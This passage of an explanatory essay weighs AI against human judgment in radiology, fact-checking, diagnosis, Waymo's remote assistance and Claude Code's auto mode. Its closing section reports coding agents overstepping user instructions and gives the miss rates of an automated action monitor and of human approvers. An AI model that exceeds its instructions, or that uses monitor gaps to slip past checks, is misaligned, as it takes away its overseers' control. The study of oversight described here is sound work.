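| The AI's prediction, treated as independent | Share of readings | Change in error when radiologists saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and looks no stronger than it is | 25.1% | −0.095 |
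| Points the right way but looks stronger than it is | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Points the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost nothing.

Paying the radiologists for accuracy did not significantly change the results. They performed about as well as the Stanford radiologists who had first read the images. About 48% of the participants did better with the AI. Experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would benefit, but Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin in which people with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. The participants saw only 50 worked examples before they started, so the experiment can't rule out that radiologists learn to use such a tool over months of practice.

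### Sending each case to one reader

The researchers then looked for the best way to divide the cases. For each level of the AI's prediction, a hospital could let the AI decide, ask a radiologist who had not seen the prediction, or ask one who had. The researchers set the price of a reading at $10 and inferred from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm was half as bad as a missed finding.

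For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost of a miss increases, the share of cases that should go to a radiologist rises to 51%, and in most of those cases the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction.

Few cases are better read by a radiologist and the AI together than by one of them alone. When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, its prediction improves the radiologist's reading, but the AI alone does even better and takes none of the radiologist's time. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists do better than the AI, and seeing its prediction makes their readings worse.

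This conclusion depends on the radiologists' mistakes. If they weighed the prediction correctly, every radiologist should see it. The AI would still decide 21% of cases alone, even at $10,000 per miss, because a radiologist who reasoned perfectly would agree with it on those cases.

A hospital could also have software combine the AI's prediction with the estimate of a radiologist who has not seen it. The 88% figure comes from this kind of combination. Agarwal and colleagues did not test it in practice, and they warn that radiologists might exaggerate their estimates once they know the software will discount them.

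The experiment tested an older research model and used the opinions of a panel of other radiologists as its standard. The panel had also seen the patient histories, which the AI had not, so the test was harder for the AI. A newer model that reads both images and notes would already have some of the knowledge that the radiologists contributed here.

### Predicting how people will respond

A designer can choose which cases to automate and how much of the AI's answer to show, so testing every possible division of work would take an enormous number of experiments. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; updated August 2026) avoids this for yes-or-no questions by estimating a single function, V(x), the probability that a person answers correctly after seeing that the AI puts the chance of "yes" at x.

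If the AI is calibrated, it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x) when it decides alone. A case should therefore go to a person when

V(x) ≥ max(x, 1 − x),

and the AI should decide otherwise. This is the rule from the example of the adviser who is right 85% of the time, except that the person's accuracy now varies with the AI's answer, because the person has seen it. V(x) already includes any laziness, overconfidence or bad arithmetic on the person's part, so the designer doesn't need a theory of them.

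The shape of V also determines whether to show the person the exact probability. Suppose some cases have x = 0.4 and equally many have x = 0.6. A designer could show 0.5 for all of them, but hiding the difference gains nothing if V(0.5) is no higher than the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6). If the same holds along the whole curve, meaning V is convex, the designer should show people the exact probability in every case they receive.

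The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the rule that selected the case. The researchers tested this on fact-checking, which untrained people can do. In July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, with a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each one. They earned 35 cents for each right answer and, unlike GPT-4o, could search the web.

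When GPT-4o gave a statement a 50% probability, people were right 62% of the time. But when it gave 81%, they were right only 79% of the time, so they would have done better to copy it. The estimated curve never bent downward significantly. The best policy was to automate statements the AI rated below 33% or above 69% and have people judge the rest with the AI's probability in view.

In September 2024, the researchers tried this policy and four others on 2,000 new participants. The table also shows GPT-4o alone and an ideal combination, which the researchers calculated from people's answers and the AI's.

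| Who decides | Share correct |
|---|---|
| People who do not see the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People who see it | 72.3% |
| People who see only one of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who do not see its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see it | 74.9% |
| Ideal combination of both answers on every statement | 75.3% |

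The predictions from the first experiment came within 1.6 percentage points of all five results. They were furthest off for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for GPT-4o are also easier for people.

### Why a separate human answer adds little

A machine that asks for a second opinion would normally collect the human's answer and weigh it itself. In the fact-checking experiment, this would have required people to judge every statement and would have raised accuracy from 74.9% to at most 75.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

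When GPT-4o was confident, a participant's answer was rarely strong enough to overturn the model's, as in the dead zone described in the first section. When GPT-4o was unsure, its probability gave participants little information to misuse, and their own decisions were already about as good as the ideal combination.

The ideal combination used answers from people who had already seen the AI's probability. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain it was true than when it gave 50%, so their answers left out some of what they could have found out. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that this loss of effort lowered the quality of people's information only slightly.

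The result may not carry over to the X-ray readers. The radiologists did worse when they saw an uncertain prediction, while the fact-checkers did not. The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, whereas the fact-checkers trusted their own judgment too much. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised the fact-checkers' accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting the weight they gave the AI. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice.

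Because V describes people's responses, the researchers could also estimate the effect of a stronger model without recruiting more people. They replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements.

| AI system | AI alone | People decide everything, seeing its probability | Best division | Share of statements given to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no web access | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
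| GPT-5.6 Sol with web access | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

It takes about 20 human consultations to get one extra right answer with GPT-4o, and nearly 40 with Sol, because people are barely better than Sol on most of the statements still worth handing to them. Giving people the final say on every statement slightly improved on GPT-4o's accuracy, but would lower Sol's by more than 3 points.

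These estimates assume that people can add as much when Sol is unsure as they did when GPT-4o was. The statements that a stronger model with web access gets wrong may also be harder for people, so consulting them might help even less. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand, they blamed 12 on wrong or ambiguous labels in the database, so Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%.

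### Microsoft's diagnostic system

CheXpert scores a single image, but language models can now work through a whole case, choosing what to find out next. On October 22, 2026, the journal *Science* published Microsoft's study of such a system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes the system as simulating a panel of doctors, who decide what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination. They then order tests, revise their hypotheses based on the results, and order more tests if needed.

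Microsoft had released an earlier version of the study as *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary and has to ask for everything else. A separate "gatekeeper" model reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it, and the exercise adds up the price of visits and tests.

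The system therefore has to decide whether the information from each test is worth the cost. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model working alone reached the right diagnosis in 78.6% of cases, at an average cost of $7,850. With Microsoft's orchestration, it was right in 79.9% of cases at an average cost of $2,397, or 85.5% at $7,184.

In the 2025 comparison, 21 American and British doctors with a median of 12 years' experience were right about 20% of the time. They could not use search engines, as Antera News (2025) pointed out. Few doctors would work on a baffling case without one, so the comparison overstated the lead the machine would have in a clinic.

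The 2026 study partly addresses this complaint. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the 304 cases, compared with 22% for general physicians without reference materials and 36% for doctors with textbooks and web search. On a separate set of emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

The doctors still worked alone. Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult, and that neither took part in the comparison. The article attributes much of the improvement to stronger underlying models and reports the best results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

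Even a doctor who is right 36% of the time might correct some of the machine's errors. If the doctors' successes were independent of the machine's, they would correctly diagnose about 36% of the 17% of cases it got wrong. Deferring to them in exactly those cases could raise the machine's score from 83% to 89%. The real figure is probably lower, because cases the machine gets wrong are likely to be hard for a generalist too. A specialist in the disease might add more, but the study did not test one.

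### Trials of doctors who can ask a language model

Microsoft's study compared doctors with a machine, but did not test whether doctors diagnose better when they can consult one. The ALLIANCE trial tested this by having 82 physicians at seven hospitals in two countries diagnose complex rheumatology cases. It compared doctors using ordinary search tools with doctors using Prof. Valmed, a language-model system certified for diagnostic support.

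Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the results. Doctors answered each case before and after consulting their assigned tool.

| Tool | Correct first diagnosis before | Correct first diagnosis after | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prof. Valmed | 22.2% | 33.3% | 94 seconds |
| Ordinary search | 23.3% | 35.0% | 206 seconds |

After adjustment, the odds of a correct diagnosis were nearly the same in both groups (odds ratio 0.99). The groups also did not differ significantly in the doctors' reasoning, their confidence, or how often the right diagnosis was among their top three. The doctors nevertheless rated the AI's support more highly, and the researchers saw signs that some relied on it too much.

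After adjustment, the time saved was 112 seconds per case, or about 37 minutes for a doctor with 20 such cases. A machine that consults humans also benefits if they can reach the same answer in half the time, because they can give twice as many opinions in the same number of hours.

The equal accuracy has two possible explanations. The software's answers may have been no better than a good search, in which case a better model would help. Or doctors may have failed to use answers that were better, and then improving the model might change little. An earlier experiment points to the second explanation. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which ChatGPT alone outperformed physicians on complex cases, including physicians who could use ChatGPT. The radiologists with access to CheXpert also did worse than the software alone.

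### What the doctor finds out in the room

In the X-ray experiment, the radiologists' estimates contained information that CheXpert's did not, and patient history improved those estimates. This partly supports a common objection to automating diagnosis, that a doctor has information no machine can get. But the history consisted of notes, vital signs and laboratory results, all of which a language model can read. Agarwal and colleagues explain that privacy law and the work of checking records by hand had kept such data out of the AI's training. A hospital that gives its AI the records removes that part of the doctor's advantage.

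The physical examination is different, since somebody has to perform it. Microsoft's system could ask what an examination found because a doctor had already examined the patient and recorded the findings for the published case. In a clinic, it would have to ask a person to press on the abdomen or listen to the heart. As with the cues discussed earlier, it may need only what that person noticed, not their diagnosis.

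Comparisons on written cases can't measure how much a doctor learns from the patient beyond what ends up in the notes. In Microsoft's exercise, the doctors and the machine questioned the same gatekeeper and could obtain the same facts, but neither could obtain findings that nobody had recorded. A doctor who can tell when a patient looks much sicker than the chart suggests had no chance to use that skill.

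Emergency departments provide a somewhat more realistic test. An April 2026 study in *Science* found that OpenAI's o1, by then an old model, diagnosed real emergency patients better than experienced doctors did. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that the model may be especially useful early in care, when information is limited, but recommends using it alongside doctors until researchers have tested it on patients as they arrive. Microsoft also plans a hospital study. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the company's published results come from a simulation and do not show whether patients fared better.

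### Choosing a treatment

Diagnosis usually has one right answer, which a machine can learn from past cases. Andrew Parsons, a doctor at the University of Virginia who studies medical decisions, argues in The Conversation that choosing what to do next is harder for machines. A doctor recognizes a disease by matching the patient to a familiar pattern, and language models also match patterns well. Managing the disease means prioritizing tests, treatments and follow-up, often while the diagnosis is still uncertain. Parsons concludes that doctors remain better at weighing treatment options.

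The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that machines diagnose well, and some findings suggest the opposite. epocrates concludes from the o1 study that advanced models may already offer good second opinions on management as well as diagnosis. Сизов links to a June 2026 report that Google's medical system AMIE beat doctors on key tasks in simulated disease management. Simulated patients may leave out the conflicts and half-stated worries that make real treatment decisions difficult, but these results make it unsafe to assume that doctors will keep their lead.

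A patient's wishes are a stronger reason to consult someone. Suppose the AI estimates a 10% probability of a disease. One patient thinks missing it would be 20 times as bad as needless treatment, while another, who dreads the side effects, puts the ratio at 5. Their treatment thresholds, calculated as in the first section, are about 4.8% and 16.7%, so the first patient should have the treatment and the second should not. The two patients may have identical scans, so the AI can't learn which of them wants the treatment by reading the scans better.

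A machine could ask patients directly about their wishes. But a doctor who has known a patient for years may guess those wishes well, or notice that the patient has misunderstood the choice. The doctor's opinion is useful to the extent that it adds something the patient would not have told the machine.

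## Driverless taxis that ask remote staff

A driverless taxi usually has less time than a doctor to get a second opinion, because it is in traffic with other drivers waiting behind it. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. When one of its cars can't interpret a scene, it can send a question to a person in a distant office. In San Francisco, too many cars sent questions at once, and in Austin, a remote worker gave a car a wrong answer about a school bus.

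### What a remote assistant does

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the car's request for help to phoning a friend. The car sends a question to a remote assistant, who looks at live video from its outside cameras, which can be rewound, and a 3D picture of what it has detected. For example, if the cones at a construction site stand in an unusual pattern, the car may ask which lane they close. In harder cases, the assistant can propose a path or tell the car to use a particular lane.

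Remote staff do not steer or brake the car. The car combines their answer with its own observations and can reject it, so in principle it does not defer to them. It keeps monitoring the road while it waits, and Waymo reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of such situations without help.

Some American staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to clear a lane. Waymo told the Senate that these staff had never done this outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). If a stopped car can't continue, a roadside crew may have to collect it.

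In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for its 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). They respond only when a car requests help and don't monitor the cars continuously. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

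For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven self-driving companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often their cars request help from remote staff, and all seven refused to answer. But Waymo's own figures put an upper limit on the help its cars get. Seventy people on duty around the clock work about 11,800 hours a week, and the cars give more than 400,000 rides in that time, so staff spend less than two minutes per ride on average, even if they are never idle. The cars therefore do most of their driving unaided, and Waymo can employ so few assistants only because its cars rarely need help at the same moment.

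### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars could handle dark signals by treating them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day.

Sometimes, however, a car asked for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the outage caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog. Cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested.

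The county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Fortune put Waymo's San Francisco fleet at hundreds of cars, so the 1,500 may count stops rather than separate cars. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo paused its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

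In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written before Waymo explained what had happened, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested several possible causes. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, rejected everything the assistants proposed, or sent more requests than the company's system could sort and assign. Waymo's account supports the last. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff have to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately.

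### How a queue raises the price of an answer

An example with invented figures shows how fast a backlog can form. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars and 20 assistants, and each answer takes half a minute, so together they can answer 40 questions a minute. On an ordinary day, each moving car asks a question every 100 minutes, so about 10 questions arrive each minute and hardly any car has to wait.

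During a power cut, each moving car sends remote staff a question every 10 minutes, so at first 100 questions arrive each minute. After half an hour, about 570 cars are stopped, waiting for answers. The number levels off at 600 because waiting cars send no new questions. By then, an answer takes 15 minutes to arrive.

| Situation | Assistants | Each moving car asks every | Cars standing still | Time to get an answer |
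|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 20 | 100 minutes | 5 | 0.5 minutes |
| Power cut | 20 | 10 minutes | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Power cut, twice the staff | 40 | 10 minutes | 200 | 2.5 minutes |
| Power cut, half the questions | 20 | 20 minutes | 200 | 5 minutes |
| Power cut, a third of the questions | 20 | 30 minutes | 16 | About 0.5 minutes |

A car that requests a confirmation blocks its lane for half a minute on an ordinary day and for 15 minutes in the power cut, so the confirmation must be worth 30 times as much in the power cut to justify asking. Each question also delays every question behind it. A car that applies the rule for asking as if every consultation were equally disruptive ignores both effects and keeps asking. The rule can therefore be right for a single car, and for the whole fleet on most days, but still jam a city during a power cut.

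Preventing the queue by hiring is expensive. In the example, it would take about 50 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of questions by two thirds would work just as well, provided the cars can do without the answers.

Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. An update would tell every car about regional outages so that it could cross dark intersections more decisively. This makes sense because the cars were all sending requests about the same event. Once someone confirms that the power is out, the whole fleet can use that answer, much as KataGo could use a few hand-made ring positions in all its later games.

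Asking less is also risky. During the outage, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where cars should not have followed the four-way-stop rule. A car that crosses dark intersections without asking must be able to tell when an officer is directing traffic there. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that Waymo recalled its cars for a software update in November 2026 because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where people direct traffic by hand.

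Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, told reporters that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had problems. He called the jam an "operational management failure" and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Pulling over early would have left some passengers without rides, but it would have kept more streets open for ambulances.

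### The school bus in Austin

On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required the car to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what followed in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

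The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three ordinary passenger cars passed the bus in the lane beside it before the Waymo car asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth went by before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a fifth passenger car followed it. Nobody was hurt.

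These findings are preliminary, and the board has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Even after that report, the board can only make recommendations.

Markey's office asks whether the assistant had an American driver's license and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely explanation. Waymo accepts foreign licenses for its overseas staff, but this assistant was in Michigan. Signals to its American centers typically take about 0.15 seconds each way, which is too short to matter when a bus is stopped with its stop arms out. A serious video fault or a hasty look could have misled the assistant. People who answer many similar questions may also start to approve by habit, a problem discussed in the section on coding agents.

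### When the car should ignore the answer

The car's own choice to stop was right. If passing a bus while children are boarding is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should drive on only when the probability that the signals are active is below about 0.1%.

If the car starts at 50%, a "no" from an assistant who is right 95% of the time lowers that probability only to 5%, which is still 50 times too high. The assistant would have to be right 99.9% of the time for a "no" to justify driving on. If the assistant is less reliable than that, the car should stay where it is whatever the answer, so asking has no value and does harm if the car drives on after a "no".

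The car in Austin could also have waited until it saw the stop arms fold back, since it had no passenger to delay. Under a safer rule, the car could accept a "yes" immediately, because a mistaken "yes" only makes it wait longer, but a "no" would have to match its own camera footage or a second assistant's answer.

All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But in Austin, a car that had stopped on its own drove on after remote staff gave it one wrong answer. The ability to reject advice only protects people if the car can detect that the advice is dangerous, and it may not be able to, because a car usually asks for help when it is unsure.

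Stopping isn't always cautious, however. Stopping for a school bus protects children, but in San Francisco it delayed an ambulance. Smith argues that a car has not reached a safe state if it pauses in a busy lane, where a human driver wouldn't. He would arguably put such a car at level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the car manages by itself. So a car can't simply stop whenever it is unsure, but has to work out what stopping would do in that place.

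Waymo's software had also made the dangerous choice by itself. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, describes a fault in an August 2025 software release. Cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on because the software determined that they were holding up the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and finished updating the cars on November 17, 2025.

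In November 2026, the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars and said most of the incidents it had found came after that update, as Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The regulator keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't work out how many involved a remote assistant.

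Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey that estimated about 39.3 million illegal passes a year in the United States. Koopman nevertheless estimates that Waymo's record around school buses is perhaps 10 times worse than human drivers', though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running. Waymo refused, although stopping would have avoided the problem without better software or better remote assistants.

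### The case for stronger remote help

Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* argues that remote assistants already do part of the driving. An assistant who tells a car what color a traffic light is has performed a driver's task, whatever the company calls it. Koopman doesn't conclude from such incidents that the assistants should go. He thinks the industry has long expected to outgrow them and has been wrong each time. In his view, what matters is whether the car and the assistant together are safe enough. In Austin they did worse together than the car would have done by staying put, so tests of the car alone can't show whether the pair is safe enough.

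Events on California's freeways support his view that the cars still need people. On November 11, 2026, the state barred Waymo from all its freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and that another had apparently tried to get around a Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers slow all lanes at once. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. After the ban, Waymo also limited freeway driving in its other markets, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

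A remote assistant looking at the video would probably have recognized a closed road. But more assistants help only if the car sends a question, and nothing prompts it to do so when it mistakes a closure for an open lane. Similarly, KataGo showed no uncertainty until its ring was almost lost. Someone has to teach the software to recognize such situations or keep the cars away from them.

At a hearing in San Francisco on March 2, 2026, city officials said that Waymo had been unacceptably slow to respond to emergency services and other city staff, taking almost an hour in one case. The company said that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, so routine confirmations held up calls from people who urgently needed a car moved. Waymo has since started ranking problems by priority and given its hotline staff more training.

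The officials also asked for the ratio of remote staff to cars and for a date when Waymo would have more capacity. Waymo's representatives declined to give either. The company had published worldwide totals two weeks earlier, but it is hard to tell from them how many assistants would be free during a blackout in one city.

Some problems need a person at the scene. When a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, a police officer got in and drove the car away, as Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports. Remote staff who can only advise can do little if the car won't move. Letting them drive would remove that limit, and Tesla already allows its staff to do so at up to 10 mph. But the car could then no longer reject a bad instruction, and a slow connection would become far more dangerous.

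### Rules for remote staff

The office of Senator Edward J. Markey found in March 2026 that no federal standards governed remote assistance. It objects to Waymo's use of overseas staff. They make up about half of the company's assistants, and Waymo doesn't require them to hold American licenses. The office also notes that the companies' average one-way delays range from about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds and that each company decides for itself how much delay is safe. It announced that Markey had asked the federal regulator to investigate and was preparing a bill to restrict the use of remote operators.

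California has gone further on emergencies with AB 1777, a law that covers how driverless vehicles and first responders deal with each other, including electronic boundaries that keep cars out of emergency scenes. San Francisco officials expect Waymo to comply with it, and they want companies and city agencies to prepare joint plans for disasters. These measures deal with cars that are already in the way, but don't set how many assistants must be available to stop cars from getting stuck.

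In San Francisco, the cars waited because nobody was free to answer, and a connection 0.1 seconds faster would have made no difference. Licenses and connection speeds are easy to regulate, and it is reasonable to require people who interpret American roads to know local traffic law, but a more useful requirement would be a test of how long cars wait when much of a city's fleet asks for help at once. Such a test will matter more as the fleet grows. Hogan's outlet, InsideEVs, reports that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At the February 2026 ratio of assistants to cars, it would need about 470 assistants on duty at all times, and even they could fall behind if thousands of cars met dark traffic signals at once.

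## Coding agents that ask for permission

A coding agent can stop to ask questions much more often than a driverless taxi can, because its pauses only keep the user waiting, while a stopped taxi can block a street. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. The user saw each proposed action in a permission prompt and approved or rejected it.

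On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In auto mode, a separate AI model checks actions in the user's place (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode is now the default for terminal sessions on every plan, though users can still choose to approve actions themselves.

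With this check, users are asked mainly when Claude is stuck, instead of before most actions. The check blocks actions that go beyond the user's request or could do lasting damage. Claude then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the permission prompts return.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early two-stage version of the check. A fast stage leaned toward blocking, and a slower stage reasoned about whatever the fast one flagged. Adding the slower stage cut false blocks from 8.5% of ordinary actions to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions.

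Other companies have made the same change. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 720 of which would have interrupted a person under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of those and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask in the other 3. At Cursor, which makes another coding tool, about 7% of chats with automatic review are interrupted at least once, according to *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak).

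### One dangerous command per tester

Before changing the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. A research firm recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

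The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. The check alone blocked 800, and the testers alone blocked 6. The remaining numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check approved | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A system that stops a command whenever either the check or the person objects would stop 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. The human second opinion therefore raises the share stopped by 0.6 percentage points, from 89.0% to 89.6%. Deferring to the person instead would let an additional 794 dangerous commands through.

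People caught 15% of the commands that the check also caught, but only 6 (5%) of the 116 that it missed. If they had done equally well on both, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people too, which makes the human opinion even less useful than the 13.6% suggests. But 6 catches is a small number, and a few confusing commands shown to many testers could explain the difference.

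Every planted command was dangerous, so the study can't show how often people or the check block harmless ones. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The earlier figure of 0.4% false blocks suggests the check did not succeed by blocking everything, although Anthropic measured that figure on its own employees' work, using an older version of the check.

### How little an approval tells the system

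Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so their approval did little to separate dangerous commands from harmless ones.

An ideal decision-maker may learn very little from whether a person approves or rejects a command. Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, and people reject 3% of harmless commands and 13.6% of dangerous ones. When someone approves a command, the probability that it is dangerous falls only from 0.10% to 0.09%. When someone rejects it, the probability rises to about 0.45%, so even a rejected command is almost certainly harmless.

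The usual explanation is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after seeing many similar ones. In the study, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's block rate stayed flat. Part of the testers' drop may be a selection effect, since people who approve without reading reach 50 prompts sooner.

If fatigue is the cause, each prompt takes the user's time and also makes their later answers worse. A coding agent's questions can therefore do harm even when the user answers at once, much as each taxi's question in the San Francisco power cut delayed the questions behind it. But fatigue within a session can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early on. Asking less often would not by itself have made them good reviewers.

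Permission prompts can also lead people to stop reviewing actions altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues treat this response to prompts as a security risk, along with users approving commands they don't understand. A company that requires approval for every action may therefore get less human review than it planned, and lose the automated check as well.

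### When careful review is worth the time

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and they might have read more carefully if their own files had been at stake. But they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more attentive than people at work. Neither effect is easy to measure. Anthropic, which ran the study, also sells the product.

The more important limit is that the study compared the check with habitual review. Anthropic called the early version of the check "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. If a careful person would catch 80% of the commands that the check misses, adding that person would raise the number caught in the study from 937 to about 1,030, or 97.8%. The second opinion would then add 8.8 percentage points instead of 0.6.

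Careful reading takes longer per command, but it can take less time for each dangerous command it stops. In the table, the check misses 11% of dangerous commands, as it did in the study. The 5.2% comes from the testers' 6 out of 116, and the other inputs are invented.

| What a person reviews after the check | Share of commands that are dangerous | Share of the check's misses the person catches | Time per command | Time per extra dangerous command stopped |
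|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every command, by habit | 1 in 1,000 | 5.2% | 5 seconds | About 240 hours |
| Every command, carefully | 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 30 seconds | About 95 hours |
| Only high-risk commands, carefully | 1 in 20 | 80% | 30 seconds | About 1.9 hours |

If a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, carefully reviewing every command is worth the cost only if a typical dangerous command would do more than about $9,500 of damage. For carefully reviewing only the high-risk commands, the threshold is about $190. Clicking through every prompt takes the least time per prompt but is the worst value of the three.

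Asking for permission takes up a person's time and also makes the agent wait. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three sets of code changes to review. If it had needed permission at 10:05 p.m., it could have sat idle for most of the night, waiting for an answer that takes five seconds to give. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

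Before auto mode existed, the same engineer, Kai Zhou, had started building a system in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. Zhou now uses auto mode for all coding but switches it off when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and reads each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, verifies actions by hand when they affect production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has set the check not to approve messages to other people.

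Anthropic chose these customers for publication, so their accounts don't show how common selective review is. But the accounts fit Anthropic's advice, which is still that people should review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The company also warns in its documentation against using auto mode to replace review of sensitive operations.

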